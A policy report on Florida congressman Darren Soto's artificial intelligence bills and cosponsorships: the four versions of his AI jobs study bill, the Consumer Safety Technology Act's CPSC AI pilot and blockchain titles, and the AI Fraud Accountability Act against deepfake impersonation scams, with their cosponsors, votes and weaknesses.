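# Darren Soto's artificial intelligence bills and cosponsorships in the US House

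## Soto's place in the House and his bills to study AI and jobs

Darren Soto, a lawyer and Democrat, has represented Florida's 9th congressional district, in Central Florida, since January 2017. Before that he spent nearly ten years in the Florida legislature. In the US House he first served on the Agriculture and Natural Resources committees, and in 2019 he joined Energy and Commerce, which handles consumer protection and communications. His work on artificial intelligence dates to January 2018, in his first term. He has introduced bills on AI's effect on jobs and on the use of AI by product safety officials, and has joined or helped to lead colleagues' bills on matters such as AI impersonation and shared computing for researchers.

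Soto kept his seat in November 2026, after Florida redrew its congressional map that year. CBS News' *Dan Green wins crowded GOP primary in Florida's 9th District* (2026) described the new 9th as heavily favoring Republicans. Soto beat Green, the Republican, so narrowly that the Associated Press took a week to call the race, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elijah, Soto win close congressional district races* (2026). He is due to become chair of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus in January 2027.

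The member who introduces a House bill is its sponsor. The Speaker refers the bill to one or more committees that cover its subject, and most bills go no further. A committee that takes up a bill can hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full House (congressional records then list the bill as "ordered reported"). The House debates it either on terms that the Rules Committee sets or under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure with limited debate, no floor amendments and a two-thirds majority needed to pass. The Senate must pass the same text, so sponsors often look for a senator to introduce a matching "companion bill", and then the president has to sign it. All of this must happen within one Congress, a numbered two-year term. The 115th covered 2017 and 2018, and the 119th ends in January 2027. Unfinished bills then lapse, and a sponsor who still wants one passed must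 introduce it again. Other members can add their names as cosponsors. An original cosponsor joins on the day of introduction and has often helped to draft or promote the bill, while a member who signs on later endorses it but takes on no further duty.

Cosponsoring a bill takes little effort, and Soto does it often. LegisLetter's *Darren Soto*, a profile on a site that tracks legislators, lists 151 bills sponsored and 3,507 cosponsored over nine years, or about 23 cosponsorships for each bill of his own. A bill that he has introduced four times is much better evidence of what he wants than a bill he has cosponsored.

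### Four versions of one report

That bill would have the federal government write a report on AI and the American workforce. Soto first introduced it in the House on January 18, 2018, as the *AI JOBS Act of 2018*, with JOBS standing for "Job Opportunities and Background Summary". He reintroduced it under the same name in 2019 and 2022, and under a new one in 2023.

| Bill | Introduced | Who would write the report | Original cosponsors | Last referral |
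|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI JOBS Act of 2018 (H.R. 4829) | January 18, 2018 | Labor Department | 6 Democrats, 5 Republicans | To a labor subcommittee, April 5, 2018 |
| AI JOBS Act of 2019 (H.R. 827) | January 28, 2019 | Labor Department | 5 Democrats, 4 Republicans | To committee, same day |
| AI JOBS Act of 2022 (H.R. 6553) | February 1, 2022 | Labor Department | 1 Democrat | To committee, same day |
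| Jobs of the Future Act of 2023 (H.R. 4498) | July 6, 2023 | Labor Department and National Science Foundation | 1 Democrat, 2 Republicans | To two committees, same day |

The 2018 text is short. It gave the Secretary of Labor one year from enactment to send the labor committees of both chambers a report covering:

- the data that an analysis of AI's growth and impact would need, and how much of it is available
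- the industries where AI use will grow most, and whether the technology will enhance workers' capabilities or replace them
- the skills and education that people will need over the next two decades to build, operate or work alongside AI, compared with what the workforce has now
- which groups, by ethnicity, gender, economic position, age and region, may gain opportunities and which may lose their jobs
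- recommendations for easing displacement and preparing future workers

While writing the report, the secretary had to hold public meetings, roundtables or similar events with schools, colleges, training organizations, national laboratories, technology and manufacturing companies, think tanks, the Secretary of Commerce and the director of the Census Bureau. The definition of AI was broad. It covered systems that think or act like humans, systems that think or act rationally, and anything that can "automate or replicate intelligent behavior", and it gave optimization software as an example. A route planner would count under that definition, so the report could easily have become one about automation in general.

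The House's *AI JOBS Act of 2019* barely differs from the earlier version. It added the service sector to the industries that the Labor Department had to consult and no longer named the Census director, though the department could still bring in any agency it chose. In *Testimony of Congressman Darren Soto*, Soto told the House labor committee that the department would work with the Census director, so he seems either to have missed the second change or not to have minded it.

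The House's *AI JOBS Act of 2022* used the tighter definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition roughly covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. The bill also would have required the Labor Department to consult the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, and the National Academies, the scientific advisory body. The 2020 law had already required the National Academies to study AI and the workforce, so from 2022 on Soto was proposing a second federal report on much the same subject, one that would draw on the first.

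The House's *Jobs of the Future Act of 2023* is the only version that substantially rewrote the earlier text. It made the NSF, previously only consulted, a joint author of the report with the Labor Department, and expanded the report's five headings to nine. The two agencies would have to determine how much of the necessary workforce data private companies own, and how well existing efforts to open it to federal researchers were working. They would study occupations as well as industries, separate the skills everyone needs from those specific to the most affected jobs, and identify what two-year, rural and minority-serving colleges lack in order to teach those skills. Their recommendations would have to cover eight topics, including retraining for the most vulnerable groups and low-cost, openly shared credentials. The bill also added staffing and human resources firms, the Education Department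 and several White House offices to the consultation list. It changed the question of whether AI "will" enhance or replace workers to whether it is "likely" to.

The 2023 text requires both an interim report and a final report within one year of enactment, which looks like a drafting error. Soto's drafters may have meant to allow two years for the final report. The Workforce of the Future Act, a similar bill by other Democrats, at one stage allowed two years for its full report, according to the Office of Rep. Lee's *Workforce of the Future Act Section-by-section summary*.

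### Partners, reasons and a near miss

Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, was Soto's first partner on the three AI JOBS Acts. The 2018 and 2019 versions drew an unusually wide range of other members. Ro Khanna, a California progressive, and Ralph Norman, a South Carolina conservative, both cosponsored the 2019 bill on its first day, as did two other Republicans, Elise Stefanik of New York and Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin. The bill ended up with 16 cosponsors, ten Democrats and six Republicans, according to ProPublica's *AI JOBS Act of 2019*. The 2022 version had only four, all Democrats. In 2023 Soto rebuilt the coalition with two Republicans, Lori Chavez-DeRemer of Oregon and Andrew Garbarino of New York, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, also lists three Republicans who signed on later, Brian Fitzpatrick, Marc Molinaro and Zach Nunn,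 for a total of five Republican cosponsors and one Democrat.

Soto's case for the report has stayed much the same. In his office's release *Rep. Soto Introduces Bipartisan AI Jobs Act of 2019* (2019), he and his partners said it would help workers understand and prepare for the jobs that AI creates. The release named Intel, Lyft and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as supporters. In his testimony, Soto spoke of "both challenges and benefits for American workers" in transportation, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing. By 2023 his argument was more local. In Florida Daily's *Feds Need to Look at How AI Will Impact the U.S. Workforce*, he said Central Florida needed the data because it was already using AI in tourism, agriculture and aerospace, at the Medical City hospital and research district in Lake Nona, and in microchip manufacturing at NeoCity. The New Democrat Coalition,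 a group of centrist House Democrats, endorsed the 2023 bill along with other AI measures in its *Artificial Intelligence Bill Endorsements*.

None of this got the bill out of committee. The last entry for the 2018 version in LegiScan's *US HB4829* is a referral to a subcommittee, and the 2019 and 2023 versions have no entries after the day they were introduced. ProPublica's *AI JOBS Act of 2022* lists a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the 2022 version that April, but this is probably a clerical error, because the bill had never left the House and has nothing to do with banking. Party control doesn't explain the failure, since Republicans ran the House in 2018 and 2023 and Democrats ran it in 2019 and 2022. In 2019 the chairman of the labor committee was Bobby Scott of Virginia, an original cosponsor of the 2018 version. Soto has never sat on that committee, which probably didn't help.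 Adding the NSF to the bill in 2023 may have made it harder to pass, because that gave the science committee a say as well.

The idea came closest to a floor vote at the start of 2022, when Soto and Krishnamoorthi offered their report as an amendment to the America COMPETES Act, a very large House bill on semiconductors and research. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–31* (2022) almost exactly matches the bill that Soto introduced separately the next day. The Rules Committee cleared the amendment for the floor and allotted it ten minutes of debate in *House Report 117-241* (2022). That did not mean the House had adopted it, but the larger bill passed on February 4 with hundreds of amendments, as Maurer (2022) reported in *House Passes Sweeping America COMPETES Act*. The Senate never accepted that version, and the effort led instead to a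 narrower law, the CHIPS and Science Act. The report probably did not survive, since Soto introduced it again in 2023.

In 2025, Chavez-DeRemer, the leading Republican on the 2023 bill, became Secretary of Labor and took charge of the department that would have written the bill's report. She had told Florida Daily that the country should do the study "sooner rather than later", and a secretary can commission research without an act of Congress, so her appointment arguably gave the study a better chance than the bill ever had. That July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for a research hub in her department to analyze AI's effect on the labor market. The plan also gave the department the lead on training people to build and maintain AI infrastructure, largely through apprenticeships in trades such as electrical work, according to FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats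 eye agency-led push to protect workers*. Chavez-DeRemer resigned on April 20, 2026 after months of misconduct allegations, and her deputy, Keith Sonderling, became acting secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Secretary Chavez-DeRemer Resigns During Internal Probe* (2026).

### What a study could and could not do

Official labor statistics count jobs, wages and unemployment by industry and occupation. They can show that call center employment fell in some quarter, but they are much worse at showing whether employers had brought in AI, lost customers or moved the work abroad. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) made roughly this argument for the first version of the bill, saying that the government collected little data on how businesses were adopting AI and that policymakers could not make informed decisions without it. The inventory of missing data directly addresses that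 complaint and is probably the most useful part of all four texts. The 2023 questions about privately owned data improve on it, since companies hold much of the detail about hiring and about how people use AI at work.

The forecasts are less reliable. If Congress had passed the bill in early 2018, the report would have arrived in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and described the skills workers would need until the late 2030s. Most of that description would probably not have held up. A 2019 baseline would still be useful today, but only as a record of the workforce before ChatGPT. None of the bill's versions provides for regular updates, which is a serious gap for a subject that changes this fast.

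The texts also provide no money and no power to compel anyone. The Labor Department would have had to find the staff and budget itself, and companies could have refused to share their payroll data. Retraining and help for displaced workers appear only as topics for recommendations, which Congress could ignore. These limits presumably allowed Khanna and Norman to sign the same bill, and they may also be why no chairman ever felt much pressure to advance it.

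### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Soto does not appear to have reintroduced the proposal. As of May 2026, LegisLetter's list of his bills included no AI jobs bill in the 119th Congress, but it did include a new version of his Consumer Safety Technology Act, which covers AI in product safety enforcement. Others have since produced much of what he wanted. The National Academies published their study of AI and work in late 2024, and other members have introduced bills that go further than his.

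Blunt Rochester, his 2023 partner, is now a senator. In December 2025 she introduced the Workforce of the Future Act with Senators Mazie Hirono and Adam Schiff. It would require a report much like Soto's from the departments of Labor, Commerce and Education within a year. It would also provide $250 million in grants, with $160 million for technology education and $90 million for training workers in the occupations most affected. FedScoop listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the American Federation of Teachers among its backers. The grants address the largest gap in Soto's design, but they make the act a spending bill, and its three Senate sponsors were all Democrats.

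Other proposals call for ongoing counts instead of a single report. Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts* describes a Senate bill that would make publicly traded companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4476* (2026), from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, relies on voluntary disclosure by companies that develop or use AI and on reporting by the Labor Department. Compulsory reporting would yield fuller figures, though an employer would still have to decide which layoffs were "because of AI", and has reasons to overstate or understate the number. Even so, quarterly figures would give Congress more current information than a one-time report could.

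The most likely successor to Soto's bill on AI and jobs may be the AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act, which would direct the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department agency that compiles official employment figures, to report on how workplaces use AI. Rep. Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in June 2026. His office said in *Chairman Walberg Leads Bill to Modernize Workforce Data for Age of AI* (2026) that the bill aims to close "a critical data gap". The Center for Data Innovation had made the same complaint eight years earlier. The bill went to the Education and Workforce Committee, which Walberg chairs and where all four versions of Soto's bill had stalled.

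## The Consumer Safety Technology Act: AI for product safety enforcement

Soto's jobs bills never left committee, but the House has passed the Consumer Safety Technology Act four times since 2020, the last two with Soto as sponsor. The Senate has never passed it. The bill would require the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that polices dangerous toys, furniture, appliances and other consumer goods, to try out AI in its work. It would also require federal reports on blockchain and digital tokens, the technology behind cryptocurrency. Soto introduced the current version, H.R. 1770, on March 3, 2025.

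### What H.R. 1770 would require

The AI program is in the first of the bill's three titles. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Consumer Safety Technology Act*, the text that passed in July 2025, the CPSC would have one year from enactment to start a pilot. It would have to use AI for at least one of four purposes:

- tracking trends in injuries from consumer products
- identifying hazards in those products
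- watching stores and websites for recalled goods, new or used
- picking out imports that the law already bars from the country

The agency could choose only the easiest of the four. It would have to consult AI experts, data scientists, cybersecurity experts, retailers, manufacturers and consumer safety groups. Within a year of the pilot's end, it would publish a report to Congress on what it had learned and how much AI had improved its work.

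The bill defines "token" but not "artificial intelligence", so a fairly simple statistical tool might satisfy it. It also sets no length for the pilot, and because the report's deadline runs from the pilot's end, the CPSC would never have to report if it kept extending the pilot. The bill provides no money. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025), the official report on the bill, found that it would create no new budget authority and would amend no existing statute. The CPSC could probably run such a pilot today without asking Congress, but the bill would require it to do so and to publish the results.

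Title II is about blockchain, a shared digital record that is copied across many computers and very hard to alter. The Secretary of Commerce would have a year to study how blockchain could protect consumers, mainly from fraud, and another six months to publish the results. The study would cover existing and emerging uses, investment trends, risks, partnerships between government and business, and federal rule changes that might encourage anti-fraud uses.

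Title III would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, a year to report on its cases and other efforts against token fraud. Tokens are transferable digital units recorded on a blockchain, including cryptocurrencies. The FTC would also recommend any legislation it wanted. Neither title would impose a rule on anyone outside the government.

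### A recalled sleeper for sale

In the Congressional Record's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2020), Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, gave an example of what the pilot might do. Investigators had linked the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play and similar inclined infant sleepers to dozens of infant deaths, but months after the sleepers were recalled, Consumer Reports found people still selling them on Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist.

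If a parent lists a recalled rocker as "baby rocker, great condition", with a photo and no brand name, a keyword search for the recalled model would miss it. Software that compares photos and descriptions with recall notices could catch it, and could go through far more listings than any team of people. A match would still need checking, because some recalls cover only certain models or production dates, and others let the owner keep the product after a repair. Current AI models could do much of that checking and draft a notice to the website.

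The CPSC would then have to rely on its existing powers. Selling a recalled product is already illegal, and the agency can ask the website to remove the listing or warn the seller. In serious cases it can go to court or seek civil penalties, but those penalties require a knowing violation, which is hard to prove against a parent clearing out a garage. Even if the listing is removed, the sleeper may appear on another site the following week. The bill would not address any of these problems. It would help the agency find more illegal listings, which would add to the work of the staff who handle them.

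Tracking injuries may be the better use of the pilot, because an early warning from injury reports can lead to a recall of every unit sold, while a takedown removes one sleeper from sale. In the same debate, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who sponsored the first two versions of the bill, cited exploding laptops, defective USB chargers and furniture that tips over. He argued that spotting such hazards sooner would bring faster recalls and save lives.

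### How the bill became Soto's

| Bill | Sponsor | House passage | Outcome in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8128 | McNerney | September 29, 2020, by voice vote | Not passed |
| H.R. 3723 | McNerney | June 23, 2021, probably 325–103 in a group of bills | Not passed |
| H.R. 4814 | Soto | May 14, 2024, by voice vote | Not passed |
| H.R. 1770 | Soto | July 14, 2025, 336–36 | In committee in mid-2026 |

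McNerney and Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, not Soto, wrote the AI part as a separate bill, the AI for Consumer Product Safety Act. In September 2020 the Energy and Commerce Committee combined it with two blockchain bills. Soto had led the Blockchain Innovation Act with Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and the Digital Taxonomy Act with Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican. The blockchain bills became titles II and III.

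McNerney reintroduced the package on June 4, 2021, with Burgess, Soto, Guthrie and Davidson, according to Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 3723* (2021). Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* dates its passage to June 23. The Consumer Federation of America's *House Passes Critically Important Children's Product Safety Bills* (2021) gives a tally of 325 to 103 for a group of product safety bills that day, and H.R. 3723 was probably among them.

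McNerney left Congress in January 2023, and Soto took over the whole package that year, working with Burgess, Guthrie and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is Soto's most successful AI bill, but it began as another member's, and his own contribution was mostly about blockchain. He has sponsored the AI pilot in two Congresses and brought it through the House both times, which suggests his support is sincere. Still, the bill is weaker evidence of his own ideas about AI than the jobs bills are.

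The AI title has hardly changed since 2020. The main change gives the CPSC a year after the pilot to report, up from 180 days. The blockchain titles have changed more. The 2020 and 2021 versions would have required the Commerce Department to identify where clearer regulation would encourage domestic blockchain innovation. They would also have required yearly FTC reports through fiscal year 2024, with recommendations for protecting consumers and for promoting competition and innovation in the token business. By the time H.R. 4814 reached the House floor, it no longer included the Commerce requirement or the recommendations on competition and innovation, and it required only a single FTC report. H.R. 1770 keeps that narrower text.

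### Soto and cryptocurrency

Soto's speeches on the bill have been friendlier to the cryptocurrency industry than its current text. In the Congressional Record's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2021), he spoke mostly about blockchain and cryptocurrency. He said cryptocurrency would let small businesses sell services abroad without the cost of exchanging currencies, and would help people send money to relatives in other countries. He called the blockchain study a first step toward a "Blockchain Center of Excellence" in the Commerce Department. He also cited ransomware, tax evasion and market volatility as reasons for Congress to act early.

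Three years later, in the Congressional Record's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2024), he said the country would eventually need "rules of the road" for blockchain. He argued that clearer law would help cryptocurrency firms grow in the United States and protect consumers from schemes such as pump and dump, in which promoters hype a token to raise its price and then sell their own holdings.

A member can reasonably want both, but the two aims conflict when a rule that protects buyers would reduce the industry's business. The bill does not give either aim priority. In its findings, Congress would declare that tokens and blockchain are giving consumers "increased choice and convenience" before the FTC had issued its report. But the findings have no legal force, and the report would cover fraud. Someone suspicious of cryptocurrency would find more to object to in Soto's speeches than in the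 bill's requirements.

Soto's case for blockchain as a safety tool is also weaker than he made it sound in 2021, when he said that a record nobody can change gives data "integrity". A blockchain can show that an entry hasn't changed since it was made, but not that it was true. A factory could still lie about a toy's safety tests in the entries it records.

### Crooks, cops and the agency's staff

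By 2024 Soto was opening his speeches by talking about AI. His main argument has been that "the crooks are already using AI" (July 2025 debate, Congressional Record, 2025) and that enforcers need it too. Bracken reports in *Consumer product regulators would get AI assist from House bill* that he used nearly the same words when the committee approved the bill that March.

The argument works better for fraud than for most product safety. Someone can use AI to write fake listings or reviews for unsafe goods, but a dresser that tips over or a charger that catches fire usually comes from bad design or careless manufacturing, and people reselling old sleepers may not know about the recall. Soto's other argument, about the scale of online selling, is stronger because a small agency has that problem whether or not lawbreakers use AI. In 2024 he said that the internet is "nearly infinite", and so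 are the ways to sell unsafe products on it. The committee's report on H.R. 1770 also cites the growth of online shopping and the CPSC's responsibility for more than 15,000 kinds of products.

Soto also told the House in 2024 that, according to FTC testimony, AI would help the agency track product injuries and save money. He may have confused the FTC with the CPSC, which is responsible for product injuries. McNerney had said in 2020 that CPSC commissioners testified to the benefits of AI. The committee's report lists only one hearing, in September 2023, and neither agency sent a witness. The witnesses were two people from the car repair business, a lawyer, a consumer advocate and an expert on event venues. The report also gives the bill's goal as a mandatory safety standard for retractable awnings, evidently pasted in from the report on another bill. Neither the witness list nor the error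 counts against a pilot, but they suggest that the committee gave this one little scrutiny.

Pallone supported the bill in both 2024 and 2025, saying AI could relieve some of the strain on underfunded and understaffed agencies but could not replace proper funding. Soto agreed with him on the floor in 2024. In July 2025 Pallone added that AI also could not replace staffing levels or "strong, independent, and bipartisan agencies." He urged Republicans to oppose what he called President Trump's attempts to weaken or dismantle the CPSC and the FTC. In his own speech that day, Soto said AI could make the CPSC more efficient but did not mention funding.

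Mary Boyle, then a Democratic commissioner at the CPSC, welcomed the bill soon after the committee vote. Boyle (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*, also warned that the agency's resources were "increasingly constrained". Much of her statement was about the safety of products that contain AI, which the bill barely addresses. She was particularly worried about toys that simulate companionship and might manipulate children. The pilot would have the CPSC use AI to look for hazards of any kind, which could include AI toys. But it would not fund the technical expertise that Boyle thought the agency needed to assess such toys, or set any standard for them.

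Two months after her statement, Trump removed Boyle and the commission's two other Democrats. A federal judge reinstated them in June 2025, but on July 23, nine days after the House passed H.R. 1770, the Supreme Court allowed the removals to take effect while the case continued. The administration had also proposed closing the independent commission and moving its work into the Department of Health and Human Services. Pallone's caveat therefore matters much more than it did in 2024. An agency with enough investigators could use AI to direct them to the worst hazards, but one that is losing staff could run the same pilot and satisfy the law without having time to pursue the additional dangerous products it finds.

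### The 2025 vote and the Senate

Soto introduced H.R. 1770 on March 3, 2025, with Trahan and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, and the committee approved it by voice vote the next day. Guthrie, Soto's partner on the blockchain bill since 2020, had become the committee's chairman, which probably helped. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, joined as a cosponsor before the bill reached the floor.

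The House took up the bill under suspension of the rules on July 14. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, managed the debate for his party and argued that the government should get the same benefits from AI and blockchain as private business. Nobody spoke in opposition. The bill passed 336 to 36, above the required two-thirds. Republicans voted 161 to 32 in favor and Democrats 175 to 4, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 14, 2025* (2025).

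The Congressional Record (2025) lists the four Democratic opponents as Sylvia Garcia of Texas, Jerrold Nadler of New York, and Brad Sherman and Maxine Waters of California. Sherman and Waters are longtime critics of cryptocurrency, so the token title may well explain their votes. Many of the Republican opponents, including Andy Biggs, Scott Perry and Chip Roy, regularly vote against new federal programs. Ralph Norman, who had cosponsored Soto's 2019 jobs bill, also voted no, as did four Florida Republicans: Randy Fine, Anna Paulina Luna, Jimmy Patronis and Greg Steube.

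The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the next day. When Soto first took over the bill, as H.R. 4814, it had no Senate companion, according to Florida Daily's *Darren Soto Leads Bipartisan Push for Feds to Look at AI*. It now has one, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025), which John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, Soto's former partner on the jobs bill, introduced on September 10, 2025. Both senators sit on the Commerce Committee. In a release from the Office of Senator John Curtis, Curtis said the bill would use AI "to catch dangerous products before they hurt families", and Blunt Rochester said she looked forward to "getting it over the finish line".

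The companion has not yet helped the bill advance. In mid-2026, two pages on PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI for Consumer Product Safety Act* and *Consumer Safety Technology Act*, listed both versions as still in the Commerce Committee. The Senate has no equivalent of the House's suspension procedure. It passes most minor bills by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, or as part of larger packages. Even if the bill became law before it lapses in January, the CPSC would have until around the end of 2027 to start its pilot. If the pilot ran for a year, Congress might not see the results until late 2029, nine years after the House first voted for the bill.

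## Bills against AI impersonation, robocalls and deepfakes

Soto has argued that enforcers need AI because criminals already have it, and he has also backed bills aimed at the criminals. The most important is the AI Fraud Accountability Act (H.R. 7786), which would make it a federal crime to try to cheat people with a convincing fake voice, image or video. Vern Buchanan, a Florida Republican, introduced it on March 4, 2026, and U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) lists Soto as the only cosponsor that day.

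Buchanan and Soto had worked together before, on a 2025 bill about federal disaster aid for harmful algal blooms (Bakich, 2026, *Vern Buchanan, Darren Soto Introduce Bill Combating AI Impersonation Scams*). *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026) credits both men with introducing the fraud bill and lists Soto first. Soto said he was "proud to join" it, which is closer to the official record, since it is Buchanan's bill and Soto helped to lead it.

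### What the bill would punish

Blunt Rochester, who has also worked with Soto on jobs and product safety, introduced the Senate companion, S. 3982, with Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican. The summary of the House bill in LegisLetter's *AI Fraud Accountability Act* agrees with the Senate text on every point it covers. Under that text, U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), prosecutors would have to prove that someone:

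- falsely posed as another person, real or imaginary, in a picture, video or recording made or altered with AI or any other technology
- used a fake so realistic that a reasonable person, seeing or hearing the whole of it, could not tell it from the real thing
- intended people to take it as genuine
- intended to defraud somebody of "money, paper, document, or thing of value"
- did this in interstate or foreign communications, which would include most of what happens online

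Under the bill, a scammer would be guilty even if the target hung up without losing any money. The maximum penalty would be a fine and three years in prison, and it would also apply to anyone who threatens to commit this kind of fraud in order to intimidate, extort or cause distress. Courts would have to make convicted scammers forfeit the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime, such as computers. The offense would apply to people outside the United States, but not to police or intelligence agencies doing authorized work. The bill also extends an existing defense for companies that only provide a connection, so a phone company would not be guilty of fraud for carrying the call.

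### A cloned grandchild and an invented broker

The bill clearly covers a caller who uses AI to copy a young man's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money. Such scams do happen. In July 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of California told a Senate committee how scammers had cloned her daughter's voice during a five-and-a-half-hour ordeal, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026).

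The standard of realism could cause trouble even here, because the text leaves unclear whether the "reasonable person" knows the grandson's voice or is listening on a bad line after being woken at night. A scammer whose crude clone fooled a frightened relative could argue that it was too crude to count. The bill would not apply to a scammer who imitated the voice himself or sent text messages in the grandson's name.

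The bill also covers "imaginary" people who look or sound real, such as an invented broker who promises huge returns on video. This is sensible because a scammer who makes up an adviser hasn't copied a real person, so a law that protected only real people's likenesses would miss the fraud. The bill doesn't ban fake people in themselves, so an honest investment firm could still use an AI presenter in its advertisements. A scammer who appears on video as himself and lies about the returns would not break this law, though he would break others.

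The bill requires intent to defraud, so it doesn't cover political parody, whose maker isn't trying to take anyone's money and usually wants the audience to get the joke. Another clause protects parody, satire, journalism and other First Amendment rights, but the intent requirement is the main safeguard. That requirement probably protects the bill in court too. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that the Constitution has a narrow exception for fraud but no general one for false speech, which is why FIRE objects to state bills that ban deepfakes outright.

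Because of this narrow focus, the bill would not cover many harmful fakes. It would not apply to a video that falsely showed a candidate quitting the race, even if many voters believed it, unless the maker was also seeking money, for example through a fake appeal for donations.

It also wouldn't apply to a fake nude image that a student makes to humiliate a classmate. Publishing such an image is already a federal crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which also requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of notice, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). If the student demanded money to keep the image private, that would probably be extortion, not fraud, because the victim knows the image is fake. The clause on threats wouldn't apply either, because it covers only threats to commit the impersonation fraud itself.

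### What it adds to wire fraud law

Federal prosecutors could already charge both the cloned-grandchild scam and the invented-broker scam as wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison, or 30 if it affects a bank. Wire fraud applies whether the voice is human or synthetic. The new offense would be harder to prove, since prosecutors would also have to show how realistic the fake was, and its maximum sentence would be much shorter. It might be useful mainly as a lesser charge in a plea bargain.

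The bill's supporters say current law has a gap. In a release from the Office of Rep. Vern Buchanan, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argued that Congress did not design existing fraud laws for a time when anyone with a laptop can clone a voice in minutes, and that AI impersonation already costs Americans billions. Both points may be right, and they show that the problem is growing, but neither is an example of a scam that wire fraud law fails to cover.

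The civil half of the bill is easier to defend. It would separately ban the same conduct and have the FTC treat violations as breaches of one of its own rules, so the agency could seek civil penalties and money for victims without proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The FTC already has a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, and in 2024 it proposed extending that rule to individuals. The bill would cover impersonation of individuals by statute when it involves realistic fakes.

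But the FTC can collect only from people it can find, and many scammers are abroad. The bill would give the agency 90 days to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations originate. The agency could then sign agreements with those countries on police cooperation, and would report to Congress every year on its progress. The attorney general would review existing agreements with those countries' police within a year, and at least every five years after that. Ninety days is very little time to count violations of a new law, so the first list would probably rest on older complaint data. Foreign governments would not have to sign agreements, and those that tolerate scam operations have the least reason to do so.

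The bill would also set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. The members would include:

- the Justice Department, the FTC and law enforcement agencies at every level
- banks, health care companies, retailers, phone companies and social media platforms
- scientists who work on AI or digital forensics

NIST would have to convene the group within 30 days, hold at least one public workshop and publish advice within a year on how to detect, prevent and trace these fakes. It would review the advice every year until the program ended after ten years. Companies could ignore the advice, and the bill provides no money for the work. This may still be the most useful part of the bill, because good advice could stop scams before people lose their savings.

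The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, takes a simpler approach. According to *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2025), it would write AI into the definitions of mail and wire fraud, raise maximum fines to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum sentences of 20 to 30 years for fraud with AI tools. This avoids creating a weaker crime alongside a stronger one. But judging by its sponsors' publicity, the bill has no equivalent of the FTC's new role or the foreign agreements, and longer sentences will not deter scammers who never expect to face an American court.

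### Support and progress

In Buchanan's release, Soto said that people had used AI to "create realistic impersonations of real people" and that he wanted to "set guardrails and prevent these deceptive practices from taking place". "Prevent" slightly overstates the bill's effect, since most of it would punish scammers afterwards.

The bill's supporters include AARP, the National Consumers League, Microsoft and the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group. The bill is unusually easy for companies to support because it places no duties on platforms, banks, phone companies or AI developers. By contrast, the SCAM Act, another House bill on Steptoe's list, would require platforms to verify who their advertisers are and take reasonable steps to keep out fraudulent ads.

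The bill has broad support but has not advanced. The House referred it to four committees (Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, Science, and Foreign Affairs), probably because it combines communications law, a new crime, work for NIST and foreign agreements. As of August 3, 2026, Steptoe still listed both versions only as introduced. Other bills on AI fraud had gone further by then. The House Financial Services Committee approved several in May, including one on a federal strategy against AI fraud in banking, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026).

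By June the House bill had only two cosponsors, Soto and a New Jersey Republican. Soto was the only one of the 54 members of Energy and Commerce, the committee that matters most for the bill, to have signed on. Buchanan sits on Ways and Means, so Soto is the bill's natural advocate on Energy and Commerce. If the bill lapses in January, as seems likely, its backers will have to reintroduce it.

### Soto's earlier bills on imposters and robocalls

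| Bill | Soto's role | AI in the text | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIELD Act (H.R. 8463) | Sponsor | No | To subcommittee, May 24, 2024 |
| Roboblock Act (H.R. 7124) | Sponsor | Not by name | To subcommittee, February 2, 2024 |
| Do Not Disturb Act (H.R. 7116) | Original cosponsor | Yes | To subcommittee, February 2, 2024 |
| QUIET Act (H.R. 1027) | Cosponsor | Yes | Subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |

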